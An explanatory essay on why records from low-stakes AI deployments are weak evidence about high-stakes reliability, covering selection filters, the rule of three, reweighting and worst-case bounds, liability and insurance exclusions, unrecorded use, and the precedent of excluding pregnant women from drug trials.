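# How deployment in low-stakes domains skews the evidence about AI reliability

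## What a record from low-stakes use can and cannot show

Organisations often use an artificial intelligence (AI) system first on tasks where a mistake does little harm, and only later, if ever, on tasks where a mistake can injure or ruin someone. Caution explains some of this, and people often suggest that fear of lawsuits explains much of the rest. The practice limits what anyone can learn about the system, because most of the evidence on how often it fails comes from low-stakes uses. Buyers, regulators and the public have to judge from that evidence how the system would perform in high-stakes ones.

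Suppose a hospital has used a language model to write appointment reminders for two years. The model has written 40,000 of them, and no patient has come to harm. The hospital now wants the same model to write the instructions that patients take home after surgery, including drug doses. The model has no record of writing doses, and 40,000 harmless reminders are weak evidence about how often it would get a dose wrong.

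This imaginary hospital can illustrate some terms. Reminders are a low-stakes domain, where a typical error does little harm and can be reversed. Discharge instructions are a high-stakes domain, where an error can cause serious or permanent harm. The deployment record consists of the successes and failures that the hospital logged while the model was in real use. Exposure, the denominator of any failure rate, is the number of opportunities to fail, such as the 40,000 reminders here, the miles a car drives, or the patients a diagnostic program assesses. The target use is the full range of uses that a safety claim covers. If the supplier advertises the model as safe for "patient communication", the target use includes both reminders and dosing instructions, but the record covers only the reminders.

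### Four filters between a failure and the evidence

A failure can drop out of the evidence at four points. The first is deployment selection, the non-random choice of where to use a system. A failure can't happen if nobody uses the system where it would occur. The hospital chose reminders because mistakes in them would do little harm, so the system had no chance to make a dose error. Bail decisions have the same gap, because a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

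A human may also intervene by correcting the error before it takes effect. If a clerk reads each reminder and fixes the wrong dates, there is no failure to log. "No wrong dates sent" is then a fair claim about the model and the clerk together, but a poor one about the model alone. If the hospital later removes the clerk, any wrong dates the model produces will reach patients.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put this into a formula. Expected loss is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They assume that the chance of a failure causing harm was 0.9 for the system as it ran, and would have been 0.15 with kill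 switches and human approval of abnormal orders. Neither figure was measured. On these figures, the same software with the same faults has six times the expected loss without those safeguards, and a record from the supervised version would not show this.

Someone also has to decide what to record. If the hospital logs only complaints, it will miss a patient who came on the wrong day and went home without complaining. Near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not, are especially easy to leave out.

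The last kind of selection is reporting selection, in which the failures people record and publish are not a random sample of all failures. The hospital may know of a dozen wrong dates while the supplier's brochure mentions none. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe similar gaps in automated driving. They warn that differences in data access and reporting rules can be mistaken for differences in the systems' performance.

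Some arithmetic helps to keep these apart. Write p for the true failure rate in the domain where the system runs, c for the share of failures that a human corrects in time, k for the share of the remaining failures that the operator counts, and s for the share of counted failures that reach the public. Then

published failure rate = p × (1 − c) × k × s

If the true failure rate (p) is 2%, intervention stops 80% of failures (c), half of the rest are counted (k), and half of those are reported (s), the published rate is 0.1%, a twentieth of the true one. Intervention, incomplete counting and incomplete reporting all remove failures from the numerator without reducing the exposure in the denominator, so the system looks more reliable than it is.

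Deployment selection does not appear in the formula because it removes both the failures and the exposure in which they would have occurred. The hospital's failure rate can be accurate for reminders but can mislead anyone who applies it to doses. Requiring an operator to report every failure therefore does nothing about deployment selection. Moving into high-stakes work doesn't improve the evidence either if the operator hides its failures.

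### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the record is honest and complete, and contains no failures. How high could the failure rate still be?

If each use fails with probability p, and the uses are independent of one another, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given a run this clean less than a 5% chance. The largest p left standing solves

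(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. The approximation is good above about 30 trials and tolerable at 20, where it gives 15% and the exact bound is 14%.

The Canadian statistician Hanley set out the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They examined published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no major blood-vessel injury had led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another. (By the rule, those bounds correspond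 to series of about 750 and 25 patients.) They wrote that it was "premature or even irresponsible" to call an operation the method of choice on the strength of one such series.

The hospital's 40,000 harmless reminders imply a rate of harm of at most about 1 in 13,000 for reminders. The record includes no doses, so n is zero, (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for any p, and the rule cannot exclude any rate of harm for doses.

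People cite this arithmetic most often about driving, because of a calculation for RAND, an American research organisation. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. The human rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required number of miles is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), the exact version of the rule of three, where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure. The result is 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

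That is the easy case, since it assumes a car that never kills anyone. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for harder questions and for less serious harms:

| What the miles should demonstrate (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
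| Rate 20% better than the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The differences across a row matter more here than those down a column. In a month, the same fleet could drive the 1.6 million miles required for crashes. Evidence accumulates quickly about frequent, minor failures but hardly at all about rare, severe ones, even when nobody has steered the system away from danger. Choosing low-stakes deployments adds to this imbalance.

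Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, with 11 crashes, two of them involving injury and none a death. For zero deaths in 1.3 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, some 210 times the human rate. Nobody thought the cars were that dangerous, but they had driven too few miles to rule it out. Developers also tested almost always with trained operators ready to take over, so the record reflects the combined performance of the car and an attentive human. Developers can reconstruct afterwards what the car would have done without the operator, but they can't observe it.

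The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials resemble the uses in question. Engineers build most automated driving systems for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system should operate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against a simple reading of RAND's numbers. A constant-rate model may suit an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but real fleets get software updates and move to new places, and both change how often they fail. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a less dramatic example, a car that stays in one city while the seasons change, and does not assume that autumn and winter miles are representative of spring and summer. So 275 million miles without a death on dry suburban roads would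 put a bound on the death rate only for those conditions.

### Changing the mix of uses

Often the high-stakes part of a record is thin rather than empty. In that case there is a standard correction. Take the error rate in each domain from the record, take each domain's share from the target use, multiply and add:

target rate = sum over domains of (share of target use × error rate in that domain)

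Demographers have reweighted results from one population to match another for about a century, under the name of standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call their version a transport formula and explain it with two cities. A trial in Los Angeles has measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and New York's population is older. To predict the effect in New York, the formula averages the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

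In an invented example, a system makes an error in 0.5% of low-stakes uses and 2% of high-stakes uses. A low-stakes error costs $10 and a high-stakes error costs $100,000. Low-stakes uses make up 99% of the record but will make up 70% of the target use.

| | Deployment record | Target use |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes share of uses | 99% | 70% |
| High-stakes share of uses | 1% | 30% |
| Overall error rate | 0.515% | 0.95% |
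| Expected cost per use | about $20 | about $600 |

The error rate in the target use is 0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 2%, or 0.95%, which is not quite double the earlier rate. The cost of errors rises thirtyfold, because high-stakes errors account for nearly all the cost in both columns and the share of high-stakes uses has gone from 1 in 100 to 30 in 100. A buyer who looks only at the error rate may think the change is manageable.

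Only a long record would show the $20 figure. In a record of 1,000 uses, only 10 would be high-stakes, and the chance that all 10 go right is 0.98^10, or about 82%. Most operators with such a record would therefore have seen about five cheap errors and no expensive ones, at an average cost of 5 cents per use. They would compare that 5 cents with a true cost of $600. Ten high-stakes uses without an error rule out only error rates above about 26%.

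The correction also depends on choosing the right domains. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the researchers know people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skill doesn't change the treatment's effect. It is only correlated with age, which does, and the correlation may differ between the two cities. People in New York may be much older than people in Los Angeles with the same language skill, so effects measured by skill level in one city may not hold in the other. The label "high-stakes" could easily be a similar proxy. Suppose errors depend on how unusual a request is, and the few high-stakes requests in the record were routine ones that a cautious operator let through. Then the 2% applies to routine requests and will not hold once unusual ones arrive.

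### When nobody has observed part of the target use

Reweighting multiplies each domain's error rate by that domain's share. If a domain has no record, we can't calculate the overall error rate without guessing that domain's rate.

Let u be the share of the target use that nobody has observed, and r the failure rate in the rest. The overall rate R is (1 − u)r + uq, where q is the failure rate in the unobserved part. Nothing in the record bears on q. It could be 0 or 1 or anything between, which gives

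(1 − u)r ≤ R ≤ (1 − u)r + u

The width of this interval is u. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the bound for surveys that lose track of some of their respondents. Investigators in Minneapolis had interviewed 106 homeless men and, six months later, could find only 64 of them, of whom 21 had a home. If all 42 missing men were still homeless, 20% of the original group had found housing. If all 42 had homes, 59% had. Without further assumptions the answer is somewhere between those two figures. (The tempting answer is 21 out of 64, or 33%, and it takes for granted that the missing men fared like the ones the investigators found.)

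Without its few high-stakes uses, the record in the cost example is purely low-stakes. Then u is 30%, r is 0.5%, and the overall error rate is between 0.35% and 30.35%. The expected cost per use is between about 4 cents and about $30,000.

More data of the same kind does little to help. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which persist in a sample of any size. Combining the bound with the rule of three gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate of (1 − u) × 3/n + u after n low-stakes uses without a failure. With u at 30% and a million clean uses, the limit is 30.0002%. Another million lowers it by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A supplier who answers doubts about high-stakes use by citing more low-stakes volume is only reducing the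 first term, which is already close to zero.

The statistician William Cochran, who had proposed a similar worst-case analysis with two colleagues in 1954, later judged that the resulting values were too large to be useful. A range of 4 cents to $30,000, for example, is too wide to help anyone plan a purchase. Manski answers this objection by arguing that the width accurately reflects what the data contain, and that researchers can narrow it step by step with assumptions they are prepared to defend.

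One such assumption in the example is that high-stakes uses fail at most ten times as often as low-stakes ones, which lowers the upper limit from 30.35% to 1.85%. If the factor is four, the limit is 0.95%, which happens to be the true rate in the example. But the limit now depends on the factor, which has to be based on other evidence, perhaps from laboratory tests or a similar system. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the inference. Manski uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for extrapolating on assumptions that nobody could defend, and it fits much of what people infer from low-stakes records.

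### The bias can run either way

So far the error rate has been higher in high-stakes use, but it could also be lower. Degtiar and Rose (2021) note in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* that a study's result can be above or below the true value for the population of interest, and the same is true of deployment records. People who use a system for serious work may give it cleaner inputs and read its output more closely than people who use it for trivial work, who may type half a sentence and accept whatever comes back.

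The example changes if the 2% is the error rate before review and the specialists who handle high-stakes uses catch nine errors in ten. Their final error rate is then 0.2%, below the 0.5% in low-stakes work, where nobody checks. Reducing low-stakes use from 99% to 70% of the total now lowers the overall error rate from about 0.50% to 0.41%, so the earlier record was too pessimistic about errors.

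The low-stakes record still greatly understated the cost of high-stakes use, since expected cost per use rises from about $2 to about $60. For a high-stakes use to cost no more on average than a low-stakes one, its error rate would have to be below one in two million. By the rule of three, showing that would take six million high-stakes uses without an error. A low-stakes record may therefore overstate or understate the error rate in any given case, but when the costs differ this much, only an extraordinary amount of checking would reverse the bias in cost.

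How much checking happens is also uncertain. Srivastava and Sah suggest that highly automated deployments might attract more rigorous testing, or might encounter more unusual cases because they process more decisions, but they give no data for either possibility. They also cite older research that documents automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, in aviation, medicine and process control. That research is a reason to doubt that the specialists in the example would stay careful. After years of error-free reminders, a hospital's staff might stop reading closely before the system handles any doses.

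### When a low-stakes record transfers

Degtiar and Rose set out the conditions for applying a study's result to a wider population. Those conditions translate fairly directly to the question of whether the reminders count as evidence about doses.

The central condition is exchangeability. Among uses that are alike in everything that affects errors, those in the record must fail as often as those outside it. For an AI system, this means that requests of the same kind and difficulty go wrong equally often, whatever the stakes. Another condition, positivity, is that every kind of case in the target use had some chance of entering the record. The system and the way of measuring its failures must also be the same in both settings, which stops being true when the supplier updates the model or the hospital dismisses the clerk.

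Exchangeability is closely related to an assumption in econometrics that data are missing at random. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible for passively observed data, and sees scientific consensus on it perhaps only for ideal randomised experiments. Deployment is close to the opposite of a randomised experiment, because operators often keep a system away from uses where they expect it to do worse or its errors to do more damage. The first of these reasons directly contradicts the assumption.

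The assumption is reasonable in some cases. A machine that reads printed account numbers from payment slips has the same task whether the payment is for $20 or $200,000, because the amount doesn't affect how legible the number is. A long record from small payments is therefore good evidence about large ones, unless large payments attract forgers. In general, the assumption is plausible when the stakes depend only on what happens after the system has done its job, but not when higher stakes bring different inputs, different users or an adversary. It is implausible for reminders and doses because a dose, unlike a reminder, depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines.

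Safety standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, include formal versions of this argument, called "proven-in-use" arguments, which rest on a history of operation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* tries to make such arguments more rigorous with conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines operating data with prior beliefs that the assessor has to state and uses the least favourable reading those beliefs allow. Evidence from before a change can then reduce how much new evidence the assessor needs afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that earlier work with the same method also identified circumstances in which no feasible amount of road testing would demonstrate the desired reliability.

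A record from low-stakes use can show at most how often the AI will fail in high-stakes use, not how much those failures will cost. If high-stakes and low-stakes uses in the example both failed 0.5% of the time, failures in the target use would still cost an average of about $150 per use, compared with 5 cents in a record of low-stakes work alone.

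## Does fear of liability decide where AI is used?

The idea that fear of lawsuits keeps AI in low-stakes work is older than today's systems. People have cited that fear to explain why MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, never entered routine use, and why drug companies keep pregnant women out of trials. If fear of liability does keep AI out of high-stakes work, changing the law would change which failures can be observed. But legal reform would do little for the evidence if hospitals and firms hold AI back mainly because it works badly or is awkward to use.

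### How liability could favour cheap errors

When an AI system contributes to an injury, the injured person may have a claim against the user, the user's employer or the maker. A user is negligent if they took less care than a reasonable person would have. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and a patient who alleges it must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. An employer is usually liable for its staff's negligence and can also be at fault itself, for example for buying an untested tool. The maker may face a product liability claim over a defective design or a missing warning. Companies can also shift the cost of claims among themselves and their customers. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused, while Tesla leaves the driver responsible.

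Suppose the hospital with the appointment reminders expects each AI-written dosing instruction to save $5 of a nurse's time. The model gets 0.2% of doses dangerously wrong, one injured patient in ten sues and wins, and the average award is $100,000. The expected liability is 0.002 × 0.1 × $100,000, or $20 per instruction. A nurse who gets 0.1% wrong creates $10 of expected liability, so the model adds $10 of legal risk to save $5 in wages, and the hospital is better off keeping the nurse. With reminders, any award would be close to zero, so the saving would easily exceed the added liability.

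On this reasoning, liability keeps AI out of high-stakes work only if the AI errs more often than the person it would replace, or if courts treat its errors more harshly. A hospital with no fear of lawsuits might well keep AI out of such work anyway, to avoid injuring patients. So the wide use of AI in low-stakes work can't show that liability is the cause.

### What doctors and firms say deters them

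Doctors say that liability matters. In the American Medical Association's survey of 1,692 US physicians, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), respondents ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% putting them first. Respondents also listed coverage under standard malpractice insurance among their main requirements for a new tool. But the ranking included only regulatory actions, so it doesn't show whether doctors worry more about lawsuits than about tools that don't work. On a separate question, 88% called independent validation of safety and efficacy important.

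The same physicians' use of AI only partly fits the low-stakes pattern. Summarising research and standards of care is the most common use, at 39%, and only 17% use AI to assist diagnosis. But 30%, up from 20% in 2024, already use it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, which is the kind of work the imaginary hospital was still considering.

Legal uncertainty ranks high among European firms' reasons for not using AI, but below lack of expertise. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports 2025 figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 8.12% cited unclear legal consequences, compared with 10.32% for lack of expertise and 9.31% for privacy. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* also uses Eurostat's 2025 data, and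 reports that 53.61% of firms that had considered AI cited unclear legal consequences. It adds that only 11.1% of EU firms with ten or more staff had considered AI, so about 6% of all such firms had considered it and cited legal uncertainty. Some of them may have meant regulation rather than lawsuits. And Eurostat asked why firms did not use AI at all, which is a different question from why they keep it away from particular tasks.

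The share of doctors who report worrying about liability depends heavily on which doctors researchers ask. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pools four surveys in which between 12% and 85% of respondents raised accountability for misdiagnosis. The pooled figure is 38%, with a 95% interval from 9% to 73%. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the spread. In a British survey where 77% of respondents were familiar with AI, 19% raised the concern; in another where 28% were familiar with it, 85% did. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists named liability as their main legal and ethical concern before a tool for prioritising chest X-rays arrived. Once they had used it, they became comfortable overruling it and the worry faded. But unfamiliarity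 does not seem to go with more worry everywhere. In *Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors in western China who had little experience of such systems hardly mentioned liability, and one of them thought this inexperience was the reason.

### What courts might do

Doctors could fear liability and still be wrong about the law. Court awards would be the natural check, but most malpractice cases settle off the public record, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and the rest can take years. Settlements therefore hide the size of the legal risk, much as selective reporting hides AI failures. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used simulation because there are too few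 real negligence cases involving medical AI.

News of lawsuits is no substitute for evidence about AI reliability. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* lists cases that have led insurers to tighten their wording, including *Mobley v. Workday*, about discrimination, and *Reddit v. Anthropic*, about scraped data. These are allegations, and most of the named cases don't involve bodily injury.

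That leaves mock juries. Legal scholars had argued in 2019 that a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI would run a greater risk of liability, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, put this to a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in 2020. Each participant read about a cancer patient whom a chemotherapy dose had harmed. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023. Rearranged by the dose that the patient received, the average ratings are:

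| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard, 2020 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Standard, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard, 2023 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the AI's agreement added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023, so the protection shrank by about two thirds. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely on medical experts where American courts use juries. The physicians too judged a doctor more reasonable for accepting standard advice (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31).

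Radiology experiments give hospitals more reason to worry about buying AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had caught it.

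On those figures, if the AI flags more than about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists still miss, the average miss is harder to defend in court than before the hospital bought the tool. But the hospital should also miss fewer bleeds. Even if jurors sided with the patient 75% of the time for every remaining miss, the hospital would lose fewer cases if the tool prevented more than about a quarter of misses. This assumes that patients sue over the same share of misses as before.

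How a radiologist uses AI can also affect liability. In the Penn State account, researchers gave 282 mock jurors a case in which the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. In the Brown study, where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, jurors sided with the patient half the time, but a third of the time when they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to want good data on their tools' failures.

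All of these participants judged written scenarios in which harm had already happened and the hospital already had the tool. Tobia and colleagues warn against inferring from their results that hospitals should avoid AI, and Tacconelli and colleagues leave the question of adoption to future research. The experiments do suggest that liability pressures doctors to agree with an AI once it is in place. Doctors would then intervene less often, and more of the AI's errors would reach patients.

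### Insurers' exclusions

Some American insurers are pulling back from covering AI liability. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for US policies. It has issued three optional generative AI exclusions, with a January 2026 edition date, for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, the widest form is CG 40 47. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and invasion of privacy. Form CG 35 08, one of two ISO forms titled *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from product policies.

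The remaining form, CG 40 48 from the Insurance Services Office, removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. An insurer that uses it stops paying for a chatbot's libel but can still pay for physical harm. That choice would make little sense for an insurer that mainly fears high-stakes use.

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. It is for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusion forms too.

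AI exclusions are spreading but are far from universal. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a lawyer who saw more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. The following month, John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

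These exclusions apply regardless of how serious the use is, although losing cover matters more where one error could cost millions. The ISO forms don't affect a doctor's malpractice policy, because that is a separate contract.

### The insurance loop

A common worry is that exclusions perpetuate the ignorance that led to them. The argument has five steps:

1. Insurers have few recorded losses from AI. Many policies neither include nor exclude it, so any AI losses sit unlabelled among other claims.
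2. Without loss data, insurers can't set a price.
3. Insurers exclude AI.
4. Customers who have lost their cover stop using AI where an error could ruin them.
5. With no insured use there are no claims, and insurers know no more than they did at the start.

The rule of three shows how bad the pricing problem can be. If a hypothetical insurer has 1,000 policy-years of high-stakes AI use and no claims, the annual claim rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At $10 million per claim, the expected cost per policy could be anywhere from nothing to $30,000 a year.

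*Underwriting the Agent Economy* supports the early steps. It describes unlabelled losses as an obstacle to learning and calls exclusions a market exit "with no clear path to re-entry". The exclusions are documented. The fourth step is conjecture, because nothing in the evidence here links a customer's decision to drop a high-stakes use to a loss of cover. Timing also counts against it as an explanation of existing habits, since doctors were using AI mainly for documents before the ISO forms came out.

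Insurers would lack data even without the fourth step. If customers carry on using AI uninsured, they absorb the losses themselves and the insurer still learns nothing. The loop could therefore leave insurers without data even if it doesn't keep AI out of any operating theatre.

Some insurers, including the reinsurer Munich Re and Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's of London, sell cover specifically for AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now explicitly include AI in their policies, while American insurers concentrate on excluding it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that insurers are specialising by type of risk, with some covering poor model performance and others covering hallucination or copyright defence. Where these policies sell, insurers will collect loss data, at least on the risks they accept.

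### Other reasons to hold AI back

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 43 non-profit US health systems in autumn 2024. Immature tools were among the two biggest barriers to adopting AI for 77% of them, financial concerns for 47% and regulatory uncertainty for 40%. Liability was not among the six options, so a health system that feared lawsuits could report that fear only under another option.

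Nearly half the health systems (48%) had fully deployed AI to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40% had fully deployed it in imaging. Only 14% had fully deployed AI that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, and 2% had fully automated the scheduling of visits. If fear of liability steered AI toward low-stakes uses, far more systems should have deployed it for scheduling than for sepsis. Weak performance doesn't explain the order either, since only 19% of the systems working on diagnostic AI reported a high degree of success with it, against 53% for documentation. Imaging and sepsis tools had been in development for much longer, which probably explains some of the difference.

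Evidence from outside hospitals strongly supports poor fit with existing work as an explanation for low AI adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's surveys from 2021 to 2025 to compare 24 industries in 15 countries. Nearly a fifth of firms reported a mismatch, such as missing data, missing expertise or incompatible equipment. About a tenth reported legal, ethical or privacy concerns, and 4% reported concerns about cost. Mismatch had the strongest link with low adoption. That link strengthened over time, while the links for cost and for legal, ethical and privacy concerns weakened, even though legal worries became more common. The direction of cause is uncertain, because firms may discover a skills shortage only once they start using AI. Clinicians also mention fit. In *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care*, 75.4% of 61 respondents named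 reluctance to change established workflows as a barrier, and 67.2% named doubts about validation.

Regulation can deter AI use before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit is possible only after someone has been. Cette and colleagues find less adoption where digital markets are heavily regulated, and where strict hiring and firing rules are combined with high staff turnover.

Ease of checking may matter as much as any of these. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a US Census Bureau survey, American firms that have adopted AI use it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). A marketer can read a draft before sending it, and a programmer can run the code. Medical imaging also fits this explanation, because a radiologist can look at the same scan, even though the stakes are high. Strategy fits it badly, since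 a poor plan's flaws may take years to become apparent. But strategy fits the liability explanation fairly well, because customers can seldom sue over a business plan.

These explanations overlap. A tool that performs badly is also more likely to get its owner sued, and Cette and colleagues suspect that some firms report expected litigation costs as a legal concern rather than a cost. A better test would compare the use of one tool in places with different liability rules, such as American states that cap malpractice damages and states that don't. Until someone runs that test, liability looks like one of several things limiting the use of AI. It probably affects how hospitals use AI (with a doctor reading the scan and signing the report) more than whether they use it.

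### High-stakes use that nobody records

Individual users, as well as hospitals and firms, decide where AI gets used. Anyone can ask a consumer chatbot about a drug dose, and its maker typically warns that answers may be wrong and don't replace a doctor. The warning may not defeat a lawsuit, but it lets the company answer health questions without clearly taking on a doctor's duties.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought that more than half of their patients were probably using AI. Only 8% said that more than half of their patients told them about it, and 29% said no patient ever had. These percentages are shares of physicians, who were guessing about their patients' use, so the survey doesn't measure how many patients rely on chatbots. It does suggest that much of the use is never entered in a medical record.

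Staff also use AI that their employer has not adopted. The Census Bureau survey, which covers November 2025 to January 2026, found that workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of US firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI when the firm itself did not. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%, so those firms employ at least 9% of the workforce. Not all of this use breaks a rule. The most common tasks are writing, document analysis and searching for information, which may or may not be high-stakes. Among physicians, 71% worry about patient privacy with tools their institution did not provide, compared with 42% for tools it did.

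Liability may be shifting some high-stakes use to places where it is harder to observe instead of preventing it, but these figures can't establish that. Patients might turn to chatbots because they are cheap and available at midnight, whether or not hospitals fear lawsuits.

The damage to the evidence is the same in either case. If a patient takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, the company has a record of the conversation but doesn't learn that the patient fell ill. The doctor sees the illness but may never hear about the chatbot, so neither the company nor the doctor can work out a failure rate.

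## Pregnant women and drug trials: a precedent outside AI

Drug companies leave pregnant women out of most clinical trials, and people usually blame fear of lawsuits over injured babies. Once a drug is on sale, though, doctors can prescribe it to pregnant women even if no one has tested it in pregnancy. Excluding them from trials is a practice decades older than today's AI and much better documented, so it is a good case for checking how far liability explains missing safety data.

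About 90% of pregnant women in the United States take some kind of medicine and 70% take a prescription drug, according to the National Academies' *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024). Of the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2019, only 11% had human data on use in pregnancy. For most of the others, doctors have only animal studies. The report lists five drugs that pharmacies often dispense to pregnant women on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Only one of them, the antibiotic amoxicillin, has controlled human data.

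Trial results from other adults are a poor substitute for testing drugs in pregnant women, because pregnancy changes how the body handles drugs. It adds about 1.5 litres of blood and makes the kidneys clear most drugs faster, so a dose that used to work can become too weak. In Degtiar and Rose's terms, pregnant patients are not exchangeable with the trial's participants. Positivity also fails, because pregnant women had no chance of entering the trial.

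One patient with rheumatoid arthritis told the committee she had stopped her medication for a pregnancy that began in 2013. By the third trimester she was so ill that her doctors thought the inflammation was more dangerous to the baby than the drugs were. She restarted the drugs based on what she called "pretty limited data".

### How the exclusion began

The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors began prescribing it for morning sickness. The company claimed that no dose was large enough to kill an animal, but this didn't show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had given it to pregnant animals. The US FDA withheld approval because safety data were lacking, but the American licensee gave samples to doctors, supposedly for research, while it waited. More than 20,000 Americans took the drug, about 600 of them pregnant, and nobody tracked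 what happened to them.

If someone had followed those 600 pregnancies and found no malformed babies, the rule of three would have put the malformation rate below 0.5% (or below some higher figure if few of the women took the drug early in pregnancy, when it does the most damage). No one followed them, so doctors learned nothing from them. Thalidomide had been on the market for five years before researchers connected it with shortened limbs in newborns. The National Academies estimate that it injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

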